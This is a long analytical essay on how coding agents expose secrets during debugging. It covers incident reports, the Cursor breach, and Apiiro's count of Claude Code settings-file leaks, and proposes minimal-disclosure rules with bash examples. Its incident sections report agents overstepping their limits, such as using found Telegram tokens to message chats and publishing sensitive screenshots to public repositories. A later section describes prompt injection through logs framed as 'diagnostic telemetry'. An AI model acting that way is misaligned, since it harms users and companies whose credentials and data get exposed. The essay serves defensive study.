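There is even less data from everyday use. The blog Rentier Digital relays one developer's report of 5 distinct secrets in 34 Claude Code session files after about 30 days. It compares this with a figure of 600 secrets over 12 months and calls the relationship linear, but 5 a month would make 60 a year. Neither figure separates secrets that a command printed from secrets that the user pasted in.

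That distinction matters because agents' records can contain secrets that the agent never printed. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes research by the security company Lakera on one such case. When a user tells Claude Code to always allow a command, the program saves the command, including any key in it, to a hidden file in the project. If the developer then publishes the project without excluding that file, the key is published too.

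The best data for a proper count of these leaks may already exist. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had agreed to log them. The sessions contain about 2 million tool calls, mostly from Claude Code. An AI classifier sorted the users' requests by purpose and labeled 12.1% as debugging.

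That 12.1% is a first step toward the missing denominator, but it doesn't measure the share of actions that are diagnostic, because an agent building a new feature will also stop to find out why a test fails, and a debugging request usually ends in a repair. Baumann and colleagues also sorted the tool calls by type, and about 15% were file reads and 8% were text searches. An agent might do either to look for a fault or just to learn its way around the project, so someone would have to label a sample of the calls by purpose.

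The calculation also needs the number of secrets that each kind of call printed. To protect the developers, Baumann and colleagues removed any credentials they could find with a program called TruffleHog before releasing the data. Running the same scan on the original logs, and matching each secret to the command that printed it, would give the first real estimate of the disproportion ratio. The original logs are on public branches of the developers' own projects, so anyone may already be able to see a secret that the logging tool failed to remove. An estimate from these sessions might still be too low for agents in general, because developers who publish their logs have more reason than most to keep secrets out of them.

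## What has gone wrong with deployed agents?

Until someone does that count, most of what is known about agents in everyday use comes from incident reports. Reports from the second half of 2026 describe agents that printed passwords, published screenshots of customer records and left credentials in stored files. Most of these incidents involved exposure with no known misuse. The main exception is a breach at Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent. An attacker found working credentials in stored agent traces, used them to enter the company's internal tools, and eventually distributed malware. Only one of the incidents closely resembles the payments agent's `env` command, and it is among the least well documented.

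### Agents that printed secrets

That incident started as a routine code review. *'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it collected all the variables on the computer and exposed working passwords. The step was diagnostic in the sense that listing the variables would have been a reasonable way to find out which settings were missing, but nobody had asked for a diagnosis. A study that sorted sessions by what the user requested would probably have filed this one under code review and missed the diagnostic step.

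Udinmwen also reports that an assistant repeatedly read entire configuration files over 10 sessions, exposing production passwords and tokens for human-resources systems. This may be partly because a new session normally starts with an empty history, so the agent has no record of a user's earlier corrections unless somebody has saved them where the agent will read them.

The account probably comes from NordLayer, a network-security company whose AI Scout product appears among the article's topics. A company that sells protection against leaks has an interest in publicizing them. The article's headline also presents the story as the agent's own confession, which is weak evidence because a model can misdescribe its own session. The session's trace would be more reliable evidence of what the agent printed. "Leaked" may also mean only that the passwords entered the context window and went to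 the model provider, as in the payments example.

*Antigravity agent exposed local secrets and performed unrequested external API calls*, a complaint on Google's forum for AI developers, describes an agent that printed secrets and then used them. A user called neyzo had asked Antigravity, Google's coding agent, to fix garbled text in Telegram messages, change three button labels and add some tests. The agent was allowed to send a test message only to one designated internal chat.

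Instead, according to the post, the agent opened the project's `.env` file, which stores settings and secrets, and printed the tokens that control the user's Telegram bots. It then used those tokens to contact Telegram's servers and tried to send messages to several chats. It also looked through deployment scripts and began preparing a release. The user stopped the session and started replacing the tokens.

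It isn't clear why the agent printed the tokens. One of the scripts it created was called `test_bots.py`, which suggests that it was checking which bots worked, a form of diagnosis. But a script can test a token without printing it. The user had set Antigravity to accept every command automatically, so the agent ran its commands without asking for approval.

This report calls for caution because it rests on one user's account, without a session log. The user gave August 2, 2026 as the approximate date, which another forum member pointed out was about a week in the future. A second respondent tried a similar setup, couldn't reproduce the behavior, and asked for a log. One failed attempt is weak evidence against the report, because an agent can act differently each time it runs. The user also has no obvious commercial motive for making the claim.

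The report, if accurate, shows that the agent itself may be the first to misuse a secret, a risk the payments example leaves out. Hiding the tokens from the output would not have prevented the misuse, because the agent's scripts could still have read them from the file.

### Screenshots for reviewers

The security company Glow found exposures on a much larger scale, though from a different kind of work. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published in September 2026, describes over 13,000 internal images from more than 300 organizations, all open to anyone on the internet. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) gives the number of organizations as 343.

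In the cases Glow investigated, an agent had changed how some software looked, and a developer had asked it for before-and-after pictures so that colleagues could review the change. A person can upload such pictures through GitHub's website, but coding agents usually work through a text-based command line, and these agents found no way to attach an image there. They put the pictures in a public repository instead.

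Glow reproduced this with Claude Code running Opus 5. The researchers had the agent change the color of a header in a private Minesweeper project and show them the result. In its reasoning, the agent noted that GitHub fetches the images in a pull request without logging in, so pictures stored in a private repository would appear broken to reviewers. It also had to keep everything except one file out of the project. It concluded that the pictures had to go somewhere else and created a new public repository for them. In the reasoning that Glow quotes, the agent considers whether the reviewers could see the pictures, but not who else could.

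Unlike the harmless Minesweeper pictures, some of the images from real companies exposed sensitive data. At a manufacturer with over 100,000 employees, a developer asked an agent to check a fix to an internal billing screen. The agent created a public repository in the developer's personal account and posted screenshots that included a utility company's billing records. The screenshots were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer. Images from a financial services firm showed an internal console for moving money and a withdrawal screen for a named client.

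Companies had little chance of noticing the images. In 93% of cases, at least some were in a repository an employee had created under their own username, so a company that checked only its own GitHub account would miss those. Programs that scan for leaked secrets generally read text, so they would usually miss images too.

At one software vendor, the practice spread from agent to agent. Agents working for several engineers began publishing screenshots in early July, and within a week more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill to use on every development ticket. The agents uploaded over a thousand screenshots and recordings, roughly 8% of Glow's total, along with descriptions of features weeks or months from release. Saving a method as a skill keeps an agent from forgetting it between sessions, even if the method is bad.

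Agents may not always have chosen this method themselves. At about a third of the affected organizations, developers were running gitshot, a small open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Glow says agents found the tool themselves at several large organizations, so it is unclear how many developers elsewhere had chosen it.

In these cases the agents already knew what they had changed and were showing that it worked, so they weren't diagnosing anything. Publishing a picture is also a write, so a permission system designed to prevent unwanted changes could in principle block it, though the same system might allow `env`, which only reads. The biggest collection of leaks by agents in 2026 is therefore, if anything, evidence against the idea that diagnosis is the main problem.

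Glow sells security software, and its examples are all of exposure rather than misuse, though nobody can rotate a customer's billing history.

### The Cursor breach

In the cases so far, the agent chose to print or publish something. In the Cursor breach, the trouble came from the routine storage of agents' traces. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, which the company published on November 13, 2026, describes the following chain:

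1. Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, exposed an access key that Cursor had issued to it. An attacker obtained the key.

2. The key opened a storage bucket, a kind of online folder, that Cursor used to share data with Fireworks. The attacker copied data from it. The bucket held traces of coding sessions, mostly from 2025, whose users had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode. Cursor had permission to train models on these sessions.

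3. A small number of the traces contained credentials that nobody had redacted. Starting with these, the attacker got into some of the online tools that Cursor uses to run its business.

4. Those tools held archived source code, customer support emails, summaries of some users' conversations with the agent, and credentials that users had sent to the support team.

5. On October 29, the attacker used a credential from this internal data to plant tampered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. The copies went into the cache that serves Cursor's extension marketplace, so users who asked for certain versions could receive malware. Cursor removed them after about 11 hours and estimates that at most 5,000 users received one.

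Cursor last saw activity from the attacker on November 1 and blocked it. The company replaced every credential in use across its internal systems, including those it had no reason to think were exposed. It also rebuilt its extension marketplace, redeployed all its production infrastructure and stopped using Fireworks to run models.

This is strong evidence that old agent output can cause serious harm. In the arithmetic for the payments service, a thief who broke into one place got only the eight secrets stored there. But Cursor's attacker used the secrets from one place to enter others that held more secrets. So the number of credentials in a trace store can greatly understate what a thief could reach with them.

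Fewer than 0.05% of users outside Privacy Mode had any traces in the bucket, and fewer than 0.01% of customers had credentials exposed, but an attacker may need only one credential that still works. If the credentials that gave access to Cursor's tools came from 2025 sessions, they had gone at least nine months without being replaced. Because they gave access to Cursor's own tools, some of the traces probably recorded work by Cursor's staff, though the company doesn't say so.

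Cursor also doesn't say how the credentials got into the traces. An agent might have printed them while looking for a fault, or read them in a settings file while building a new feature. A user might have pasted them into a message. The incident with the clearest harm therefore may or may not have involved diagnosis.

Cursor has an obvious interest in making the breach look small and in tracing it to another company, though its account acknowledges that Cursor stored and shared the data, issued the key and ran the affected systems. Other evidence supports the first step in that account, but only Cursor's own statements support the later ones. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks discovered an intrusion on October 6 in which a criminal group stole secrets and billing information. In a second intrusion later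 that month, attackers reached Fireworks' development machines through a cloud provider. Cursor doesn't specify which intrusion exposed its key.

The figure of 5,000 is an upper limit on how many people received the tampered extension, and the malware may have compromised far fewer computers. Cursor told anyone who had installed the extension that removing it might not be enough.

Two other companies traced their breaches to Fireworks. Arghire (2026), in *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*, reports that attackers accessed stored AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces at Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Most of the transcripts could not be linked to a particular customer. Like Cursor's traces, they were AI conversations held by a supplier, but here the main concern is what people had written in them, which, unlike a leaked credential,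 cannot be replaced.

Uber lost data through a supplier's login, not through AI output. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, David (2026) explains that the attacker used Fireworks' valid login to read driver's license data in a cloud environment Uber had built for the supplier, and that Uber's alerts never went off. A company could stop its agents from printing any secrets and still lose data this way.

### Secrets in approved commands

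Besides stored output, secrets can end up in the commands that Claude Code saves after a user approves them, as Lakera's research showed. In November 2026 the software security company Apiiro measured how often the files containing these commands end up on public GitHub pages.

The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) describes what Claude Code writes to this settings file, `.claude/settings.local.json`. Sometimes it saves a general pattern, such as any command that starts with `npm test`. At other times it saves the exact command, including any password in it.

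When Claude Code first creates this file in a repository, it tries to keep the file private by configuring Git, the program that tracks changes to the project, to ignore files of that name. But the setting applies only to one user on one computer, so colleagues who copy the project don't get it. It also has no effect on a file that Git is already tracking.

Press coverage gives several different totals for the leaked secrets, mostly because Apiiro counted files, secrets and repositories separately. IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026), a Japanese report, sets out most of the figures, which fit together as follows:

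| Where Apiiro looked | Where it found secrets | Number of secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,122 of 104,185 files | 1,379 |
| Older versions of that file | 509 repositories | 734 |
| Shared settings files, stored agent conversations and other places | Includes 298 of 76,011 shared settings files | 426 |
| Total | 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports another 1,160 secrets outside the current copies. Of those, 734 were in older versions, which leaves 426. The article also calls the 1,122 files secrets, but some files hold more than one. Apiiro's total of 2,539 is the sum of 1,160 and 1,379, whereas using 1,122 would give 2,282.

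About 1.1% of the current files held a secret, a much lower rate than Lakera found in its earlier search of published software packages. TechTalks reports that Lakera found the settings file in 428 of roughly 46,500 packages, and that 33 of those files, or 7.7%, contained live credentials. Apiiro's rate may be lower partly because it counted a password only if it appeared beside the address of a public server, which would have missed many others. Package authors may also be more likely to have secrets in their commands, because publishing a package usually requires a login token. Nobody has tested either explanation.

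Apiiro did not try any of the secrets, so the number that still worked is unknown. One company it contacted confirmed that its key had been live. Some of the other secrets would be very damaging if they worked, including an administrator's key to a database company's cloud account and the owner password for a database of medical records. In half of the repositories with a secret in a current file, the file had been public for at least 217 days. Deleting the file would not fully remove the secret, because Git keeps older versions and other people may have copied the project. The Hacker News reports 211 copies with the same secrets as the originals.

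Apiiro and Anthropic disagree somewhat about who made the files public. According to IT Post, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, said on the discussion site Hacker News that people had created the public copies and checked them in by hand. But Apiiro traced the files in 1,105 repositories, and in 539 of them, a commit that credited Claude as co-author had changed the file. This suggests that the agent often commits the file itself, although a developer may have told it to commit everything in the folder.

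Cherny also said that Claude Code had not been removing secrets from saved commands and that Anthropic was looking at ways to prevent this. Apiiro compared 16 coding agents and found that only Claude Code wrote complete approved commands to a project file by default. Apiiro sells security products, but it would have had an even better story if a rival agent had done the same, so the finding is probably not just a result of its commercial interest.

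A user may pay little attention when this happens. A security practitioner writing for ironPeak describes approving Claude Code's commands after glancing at them for half a second, and discovering only later that the settings file, which contained database passwords and API keys, was in the project's public history. The practitioner was also promoting a free tool for finding such files, but the account is consistent with Anthropic's finding that users approve nearly all permission prompts. In this case, approving a prompt created another copy of the secret.

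Some of these commands were probably diagnostic. IT Post gives checking a database connection as an example of how a password gets into the file, and database passwords were the most common type (379 of the 1,379). But the same kind of command can change the data or add a table, and Apiiro did not sort the commands by purpose.

The files also don't capture the payments agent's mistake. Saving the command `env` would expose nothing, because the secrets are in its output, which the settings file doesn't record.

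### Requests for "diagnostic telemetry"

An agent can also expose data because an attacker instructs it to. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, hoping the agent will treat them as its user's.

Diagnosis gives attackers a good opportunity because an agent looking for a fault reads a lot of text that outsiders wrote. A website's error log may include whatever a visitor typed into a form, and anyone may be able to file a bug report for a public project. If the payments agent read the log of failed purchases, it could be reading text an attacker wrote.

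Diagnosis can also serve as an excuse for requesting secrets. Software companies routinely collect diagnostic telemetry, meaning technical data about how a program is running, and support staff often ask customers for logs and settings, as Okta's did. An instruction to gather the service's settings and send them somewhere as "diagnostic telemetry" may therefore look like part of the job and raise less suspicion than an instruction to send a stranger the database password, even though the settings include that password.

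The theory of contextual integrity helps to separate the real request from the fake one. Both may involve the same information, so the agent has to consider who will receive it and whether the task calls for that recipient. The payments company's engineers asked the agent to find a fault, not to report to anyone outside the company, so a request in a log file to do so has no authority, however technical it sounds.

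This kind of theft works only if the agent reads the attacker's text, has access to something valuable and can send it out. An agent that can read every log but contact only approved addresses is much harder to exploit, though an attacker might still read what it writes to a public place, such as a build log.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, hidden instructions caused leaks with about 10% of the skills the team ran. This doesn't show whether calling the secrets "diagnostic" makes an attack more likely to succeed.

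### What case reports cannot show

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. Cursor's account, for example, shows that credentials in old traces can lead to malware in an extension marketplace. But no collection of cases can show how often agents leak data, because nobody reports the sessions in which nothing went wrong. Glow's 13,000 images would imply a much higher leak rate if agents had published 20,000 screenshots that year than if they had handled 20 million.

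The cases also overrepresent leaks that outsiders can find. Glow and Apiiro searched GitHub, where anyone can look. The payments agent's secrets would be in a provider's records, on a build server and in a company archive, which outside researchers can't search. Cursor's traces became news only because somebody stole them. The scarcity of reports about commands like `env` is therefore weak evidence that agents rarely run them.

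Commercial interests affect which cases become public. Glow, Apiiro and Lakera all sell security products, which gives them a reason to look for leaks and highlight the most alarming ones. Other researchers can check much of their work by searching the same public sites until the owners take the files down. Companies that suffer a breach usually have a reason to play it down, and one that finds its own secrets in a private log can replace them without telling anyone.

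The reports usually record where a secret ended up but not which step put it there, which is the most serious gap in the evidence on whether diagnosis is especially risky. A password in a settings file or a storage bucket looks the same whether an agent was finding a fault or adding a feature. Cursor could find out more than anyone else, because traces normally record an agent's commands as well as their output. The company could match each exposed credential to the step that brought it into the session, and count how many steps of the same kind exposed nothing.

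## What would a rule of minimal disclosure ask of an agent?

The payments agent could have discovered that the database address was wrong without printing any of the eight secrets. A rule of minimal disclosure would require an agent to use the least sensitive information that answers a diagnostic question. Privacy law and guidance on logging already contain most of what such a rule needs. But the logging guidance is mainly for programmers, who decide in advance what a program will record, while an agent writes its commands as it works.

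### Rules that already exist

The broadest rule is in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 5(1)(c) requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose, a principle called data minimisation. If the payments agent only needs to know whether a customer's address field is empty, printing the address discloses more than necessary. But the principle doesn't specify what an engineer should have the agent print instead of the address, and it doesn't protect a database password, because the GDPR covers only personal data.

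Guidance on logging is more practical. The UK Home Office's *Securing application logging* advises programmers to log chosen fields instead of whole objects, because someone may later add a sensitive field to an object that used to be safe. Running `env` carries the same risk, since it prints whatever variables exist at the time. A coding rule from SEI, a software research institute at Carnegie Mellon University, grades data by how much protection it needs. Under this rule, a program can log access times freely, but it may write some information only to files restricted to particular administrators. It may log credit card numbers only in encrypted form, and may not log passwords at all.

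Cornucopia's *Log Content* reproduces logging requirements from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards. Programs must not log credentials or payment details, and may store session tokens only as hashes, which are fixed-length codes that can't be reversed to recover the original values. But programs handling more sensitive data must also log security events, such as failed logins, in enough detail for an investigator to reconstruct what happened. OWASP's *Logging Cheat Sheet* adds that no single checklist suits every program, and that following one blindly can produce so many alerts that people miss the real problems.

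The closest match to the payments agent's mistake is a rule for build logs. *Environment variables exposed when printed to log*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, advises against running `env` or `printenv` in a build job. The job should print only the variables it needs, after someone has checked that they contain nothing sensitive. The company rates the problem as low severity.

CLI Agent Spec's *Debug / Trace Mode Secret Leakage*, part of a guide to making command-line tools suitable for agents, rates a similar leak as critical. Many tools have a debug or trace option that prints every argument, including any key. The ratings may differ because the sources count different things as harm. Palo Alto Networks describes an attacker who can already read the build log, while CLI Agent Spec also considers the copy of the secret that enters the model's context and may reappear in later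 prompts.

CLI Agent Spec recommends passing secrets to a tool as environment variables, because other users of the machine may be able to see a command's arguments by running `ps`. This would have prevented the leak that Xia and Park found, but `env` prints environment variables, so an agent that follows this advice also needs the rule against `env`.

### What AI companies tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to minimize side effects, and neither users nor developers can override that instruction. One example it gives of a side effect is a tool request that contains sensitive user data, such as a web address with the user's Social Security number in it. The payments agent's three-letter command differs from that example because the secrets were in the reply rather than the request, but OpenAI's broader aim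 of avoiding lasting harm that the user didn't expect still covers it. OpenAI also wants the agreed scope of a task to require as little access as possible, which it compares to the security principle of least privilege.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It says Claude should never help with clearly illegal violations of users' privacy and, during agentic work, should avoid actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm. But it also counts checking in more than necessary on simple tasks as a fault, so a rule that made Claude ask permission before every log search would probably go too far.

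They generally prefer good judgment to fixed rules, except when mistakes are serious enough that predictability matters or when judgment may not be reliable enough. Printing secrets arguably meets both conditions, since nobody can take back a disclosure and an agent often can't tell what a command will print before running it. A flat ban on `env` would still be too rigid, because the command is harmless on a test machine that holds no secrets. A fixed order of questions seems a reasonable compromise, with the agent starting from the least revealing question and using judgment about how far to go.

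Anthropic may also have a more specific rule on debugging that outsiders haven't seen. Askell and colleagues mention separate guidelines on coding practices and particular tools, and say the company may use some guidelines mainly in training without publishing them widely.

### Six questions, in order

The order below combines the rules above and ranks answers roughly by how much each one discloses. No existing standard sets out this order.

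1. Is the value present? The output is "set" or "missing".
2. Is its format valid? A port should be a number, and a password that someone has pasted in shouldn't end with a stray space.
3. Do two values match? The agent compares the password in use with an earlier copy and prints only "same" or "changed".
4. Does the value work when used? The agent tries to log in to the database and reports whether it succeeded.
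5. What does a masked part show? The first few characters of a key may reveal that it is a test key where the service needs a live one.
6. What is the full value? The agent gets to this question only if the others have failed, and then only with approval and in a private place.

The order applies to sensitive values. If a database's address is no secret, the agent can simply print it.

A login test reveals as little as a comparison, but it should come after one because using a secret has effects. Several failed logins may lock an account, and a successful one may let the agent do much more than test the secret. The agent should also use a secret only for its intended purpose, so it should send the database password only to the database. If the complaint about Google's Antigravity agent is accurate, that agent went wrong here by using tokens it had found to try to message several chats.

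Masking is the first step that reveals actual characters, and how much that matters depends on how many remain hidden. If a password consists of 16 random letters and digits and the agent prints the last four, a thief still has to guess the other 12:

62¹² ≈ 3 × 10²¹ possibilities

If the agent prints four digits of a six-digit code, only 100 possibilities remain.

The private place in the last question could be the company's password vault, where a person should open the value and then tell the agent what is wrong with it. The agent's own output isn't private, because it goes to the model.

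Approval works only if the agent asks for it rarely enough that the user reads each request. OpenAI warns that too many confirmations for trivial actions could lead users to approve everything automatically. Anthropic found that users approve nearly all permission prompts, which suggests that this has already happened. An agent that asks to see a full password should say which password it needs and why the earlier questions didn't settle the matter.

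### The payments service without `env`

Suppose the payments company still has the service's settings file from before the update, `old.env`, alongside the current one, `new.env`. The database runs on PostgreSQL, and the agent works in the Bash shell. As before, the fault is that the update introduced a wrong address.

The agent first checks that all five database settings are present.

```bash
for v in DB_HOST DB_PORT DB_NAME DB_USER DB_PASSWORD; do
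  [ -n "${!v}" ] && echo "$v: set" || echo "$v: missing"
done
```

The output is five lines, each ending in "set", so no setting is missing. Next, the agent looks for mistakes in format.

```bash
[[ $DB_PORT =~ ^[0-9]+$ ]] && echo "port: number" || echo "port: invalid"
[[ $DB_PASSWORD =~ [[:space:]] ]] && echo "password: has space" || echo "password: no space"
```

This prints "port: number" and "password: no space". Since the fault appeared after an update, the agent then asks which settings the update changed.

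```bash
for v in DB_HOST DB_PORT DB_NAME DB_USER DB_PASSWORD; do
  cmp -s <(grep "^$v=" old.env) <(grep "^$v=" new.env) \
    && echo "$v: same" || echo "$v: changed"
done
```

Here `cmp -s` compares two pieces of text without printing either. The output is "DB_HOST: changed", followed by four lines ending in "same". The address isn't secret, so the agent prints both versions with `grep '^DB_HOST=' old.env new.env`:

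```
old.env:DB_HOST=db1.internal
new.env:DB_HOST=db01.internal
```

Somebody has probably mistyped the address, but the database might also have moved. PostgreSQL comes with a program that can check without a password whether a database is accepting connections.

```bash
pg_isready -h db01.internal -p "$DB_PORT"
pg_isready -h db1.internal -p "$DB_PORT"
```

The new address gives "no response" and the old one gives "accepting connections". The agent can then confirm that nothing else is wrong by logging in at the old address and running a query that returns the number 1.

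```bash
PGPASSWORD="$DB_PASSWORD" psql -h db1.internal -p "$DB_PORT" \
  -U "$DB_USER" -d "$DB_NAME" -tAc 'SELECT 1'
```

The output is "1". The agent has used the password without printing it. The command contains only the variable's name, so if Claude Code saved the command after the user approved it, the settings file wouldn't contain the password either.

All five places still receive the output, but it contains no secrets, so the number of copies of secrets falls from 40 in the original example to zero. The agent has also learned more than `env` would have shown it. `env` would have listed 40 current values, including `db01.internal`, which looks plausible, but not the old address or the fact that only one database setting had changed.

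These commands are safe only while shell tracing is off. If someone has run `set -x`, a common debugging aid, Bash prints each command with its variables filled in, so the check for a missing password would print the password.

### Tracing, cleaning up and reporting

Sometimes the agent can't answer a question from the settings and needs detailed logging. The Home Office advises programmers to turn this on only for the faulty component and only while they debug it. To investigate a web fault, for example, an engineer might record web requests but not the messages the service exchanges with other programs.

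The Home Office also advises against detailed logging in production, the live system that customers use. That is a sensible default, but some faults appear only in production. An agent that has to trace a live system could limit the trace to one component and one test request, and set a timer that turns the trace off even if the session crashes. If a tool's trace option always prints its arguments and one of them is a secret, CLI Agent Spec recommends not using the option.

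The agent should decide where a command's output will go before running it. It can send a long trace to a file that only its user account can open, then search the file for the error and print only the few relevant lines. This keeps the rest out of the model's context, the build log and the trace store. In the payments example, the agent could also check whether GitHub's debug mode is on before it prints anything.

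When the agent has found the fault, it should turn off any tracing it started and delete the temporary files and print statements it added. People often forget to do this. Reyes, in *Keeping Secrets Out of Logs*, gives the example of a line that logs a session cookie and was never removed, despite a comment to remove it after testing. An agent can avoid this by listing each temporary change as it makes it and checking the list at the end. It should not delete the trace of its own session or any other log it didn't create, because that would destroy evidence.

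Cleaning up can't undo an exposure, so an agent that has printed a secret should tell the user which one, when, and where copies are likely to be, without repeating the value. A useful report might be: "My command at 14:32 printed DB_PASSWORD. Copies are probably in the transcript, the build log and the trace store. Please rotate it." The report should list every exposed secret, since an intruder later got into Cloudflare with four credentials that the company had failed to replace.

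If the output contained personal data, the company may also have to notify a regulator. The GDPR generally requires this within 72 hours of the company learning of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the agent reports the exposure promptly, the company's lawyers have time to decide whether it must be reported to the regulator.

### Where narrow questions fail

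In the example, the agent guessed correctly that the fault was in one of five settings. If the update had instead changed a sixth, such as the location of a security certificate, all five checks would have passed and the agent would have learned little.

The agent can widen the search without printing more values by comparing all 40 variables and printing only the names of those that changed. In Bash, it can get the names with `compgen -e`, which doesn't print values. The more obvious command, `env | cut -d= -f1`, can print most of a private key. It prints the text before the first equals sign on each line, but prints lines without an equals sign in full. A private key often takes up many lines, and most of them have no equals sign.

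Narrow questions can also take longer. The agent used six commands where it might have started with one, and each command normally requires another request to the model. Putting several checks into one script would save most of that time. During a serious outage, a company might still decide that a faster answer is worth exposing a password it can replace within the hour, but it has much less reason to expose customers' addresses, which it can't replace.

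Some faults depend on the exact value. Suppose the service crashes on one customer's name because the name contains an unusual character. The name is present, has a normal length and matches the copy in the database, so the answers to the first three questions don't reveal the fault. The agent could ask which types of character the name contains, but only if it already suspects that a character is the problem.

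Hashes give less protection than they seem to. An agent that needs to compare passwords on two machines can print a hash of each and check whether the hashes match. This is safe for a long random password, but a thief who finds the hash of a four-digit code can hash all 10,000 possible codes and see which one matches, which takes an ordinary laptop well under a second. Card numbers are also weaker than they look. A 16-digit card number may seem impossible to guess, but if a thief knows the first six digits, which identify the issuer, and the last four, which receipts often show, only six digits remain. That leaves a million combinations, and the last digit is a check on the others, which rules out nine in ten:

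10⁶ ÷ 10 = 100,000 possibilities

A keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into the calculation, prevents this kind of guessing as long as the thief doesn't have the key.

Yes-or-no answers can add up in the same way. An agent can find a four-digit code in at most 14 questions by asking whether it is above 5,000 and then halving the remaining range each time, because there are 10,000 possible codes and 14 answers can distinguish 2¹⁴, or 16,384. An agent looking for a fault has no reason to ask this series of questions, but one following an attacker's hidden instructions might. A rule that judged each question separately would allow all 14, so whoever enforces the rule has to look at the whole session.

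### Do investigators need the full record?

People who oversee agents or investigate breaches have good reason to object to a rule of minimal disclosure. Microsoft couldn't confirm how its signing key was stolen, partly because it no longer had the logs. To find out which secrets an agent exposed, a company needs to know what the agent printed. And if an agent may decide what to leave out of its record, it can hide its own misbehavior.

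Much of this objection applies to incomplete records, not to minimal disclosure. The rule limits what the agent prints but doesn't require it to hide what it did. OpenAI asks its models both to minimize side effects and to document their actions clearly so that people can monitor them. The host program should write the record so that the agent can't edit it.

The objection still applies when an agent does print something sensitive. Investigators may need to see that output, but the people who search the trace store every day should not see it.

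The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor the system. Providers and organizations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, requires something else. The Act as passed in 2024 set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, so companies need to check which date now applies to their systems.

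An agent that repairs a payments service is probably not a high-risk system, so these duties may not apply to it. Even where they do, the Act generally requires a log of events, not necessarily a full copy of everything a command prints. But Claude Code keeps its local transcripts for only 30 days by default, so a company that relied on them to meet the six-month duty would fall short.

A possible compromise is to record each action in the shared trace but keep the sensitive output in a separate, restricted store. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes a version of this. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, and its conventions give developers three options:

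- Record no instructions, inputs or outputs. This is the default.
- Record them in the trace itself. OpenTelemetry considers this suitable where privacy rules don't apply or the trace store complies with them, for example during testing.
- Store them elsewhere and put a reference in the trace. OpenTelemetry recommends this for live systems that handle sensitive data, because the company can then set separate access rules for the content.

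OpenTelemetry's default probably records too little to oversee a coding agent. OpenTelemetry recommends recording the name of each tool the agent uses, but the arguments and results are optional. If the tool is a shell, the trace shows that the agent ran a command but not whether the command was `env` or one that deleted a table.

With the third option, the shared trace could contain the fields that the UK Department for Education's *Logging application errors and information* recommends for application logs, including the time, the action, who performed it and the reason for any failure. The payments agent's original mistake might then appear like this:

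```
time:     14:32:07
agent:    build-server-2
command:  env
purpose:  find a missing database setting
result:   succeeded, 40 lines
output:   restricted store, item 7f3a
```

An engineer could see from this entry that the agent had run a risky command, and a security investigator with the right access could open item 7f3a to find out which secrets to rotate. The host program would also need to check the command itself for secrets, because many of the commands that Claude Code saved contained passwords.

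This design is unfinished, as OpenTelemetry still lists a common way of recording the references as yet to be written. According to OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions*, the project has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, so some details may have changed. The design also protects only the company's own records. The model provider may have a copy of any output sent to the model, so the agent still needs to avoid printing secrets.

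Keeping secrets in a restricted store would hinder investigators even if it worked well. They would need permission to open the store, which could delay them by hours during a breach. If a stolen key turned up on the internet, they could no longer find the session that had printed it by searching the shared trace for the key. The company could restore some of this ability by putting a keyed hash of each secret in the trace, but only for values that its software had recognized as secrets.

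Automatic monitors that look for misbehaving agents would have a similar problem. The shared entry would show that an agent had read a log, but not that the log contained an attacker's instructions. Giving the monitor access to the restricted store would solve this, but it would also expose the secrets to one more reader, and perhaps to one more AI provider if the monitor is itself a model.

The hardest choice is how long to keep the restricted output. If the company deletes it after 30 days and discovers a breach after 90, the trace will refer to output that no longer exists. If it keeps everything for years, it builds a collection much like the one stolen from Cursor. Promptly rotating exposed passwords and keys makes keeping them for a long time much less dangerous, but rotation doesn't protect customers' personal data, so a company might reasonably delete that sooner.

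## Can tools keep secrets out of diagnostic output?

A rule of minimal disclosure works only if the agent follows it. If it doesn't, it can still run `env`, which prints environment variables and any secrets they contain. Companies can add software that limits the damage even when the agent breaks the rule. Redaction removes secrets from the output, but it misses some. A credential broker uses a secret on the agent's behalf so that the model never receives it, though this does little for personal data. Information-flow control labels sensitive data and blocks it from going where it shouldn't, but in tests it has also stopped agents from finishing many of their tasks.

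### How redaction finds a secret

Redaction software has to recognize a secret before it can mask it. Most tools start with patterns that describe what a type of secret looks like, such as a fixed prefix followed by 40 letters and digits. *SecretSifter* (Gorijala, 2026) describes a web traffic scanner with 134 such patterns, plus 52 that apply only if a keyword for the service appears near the value.

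Many scanners also score how random a string looks, because keys are usually random and ordinary words aren't. The usual score is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

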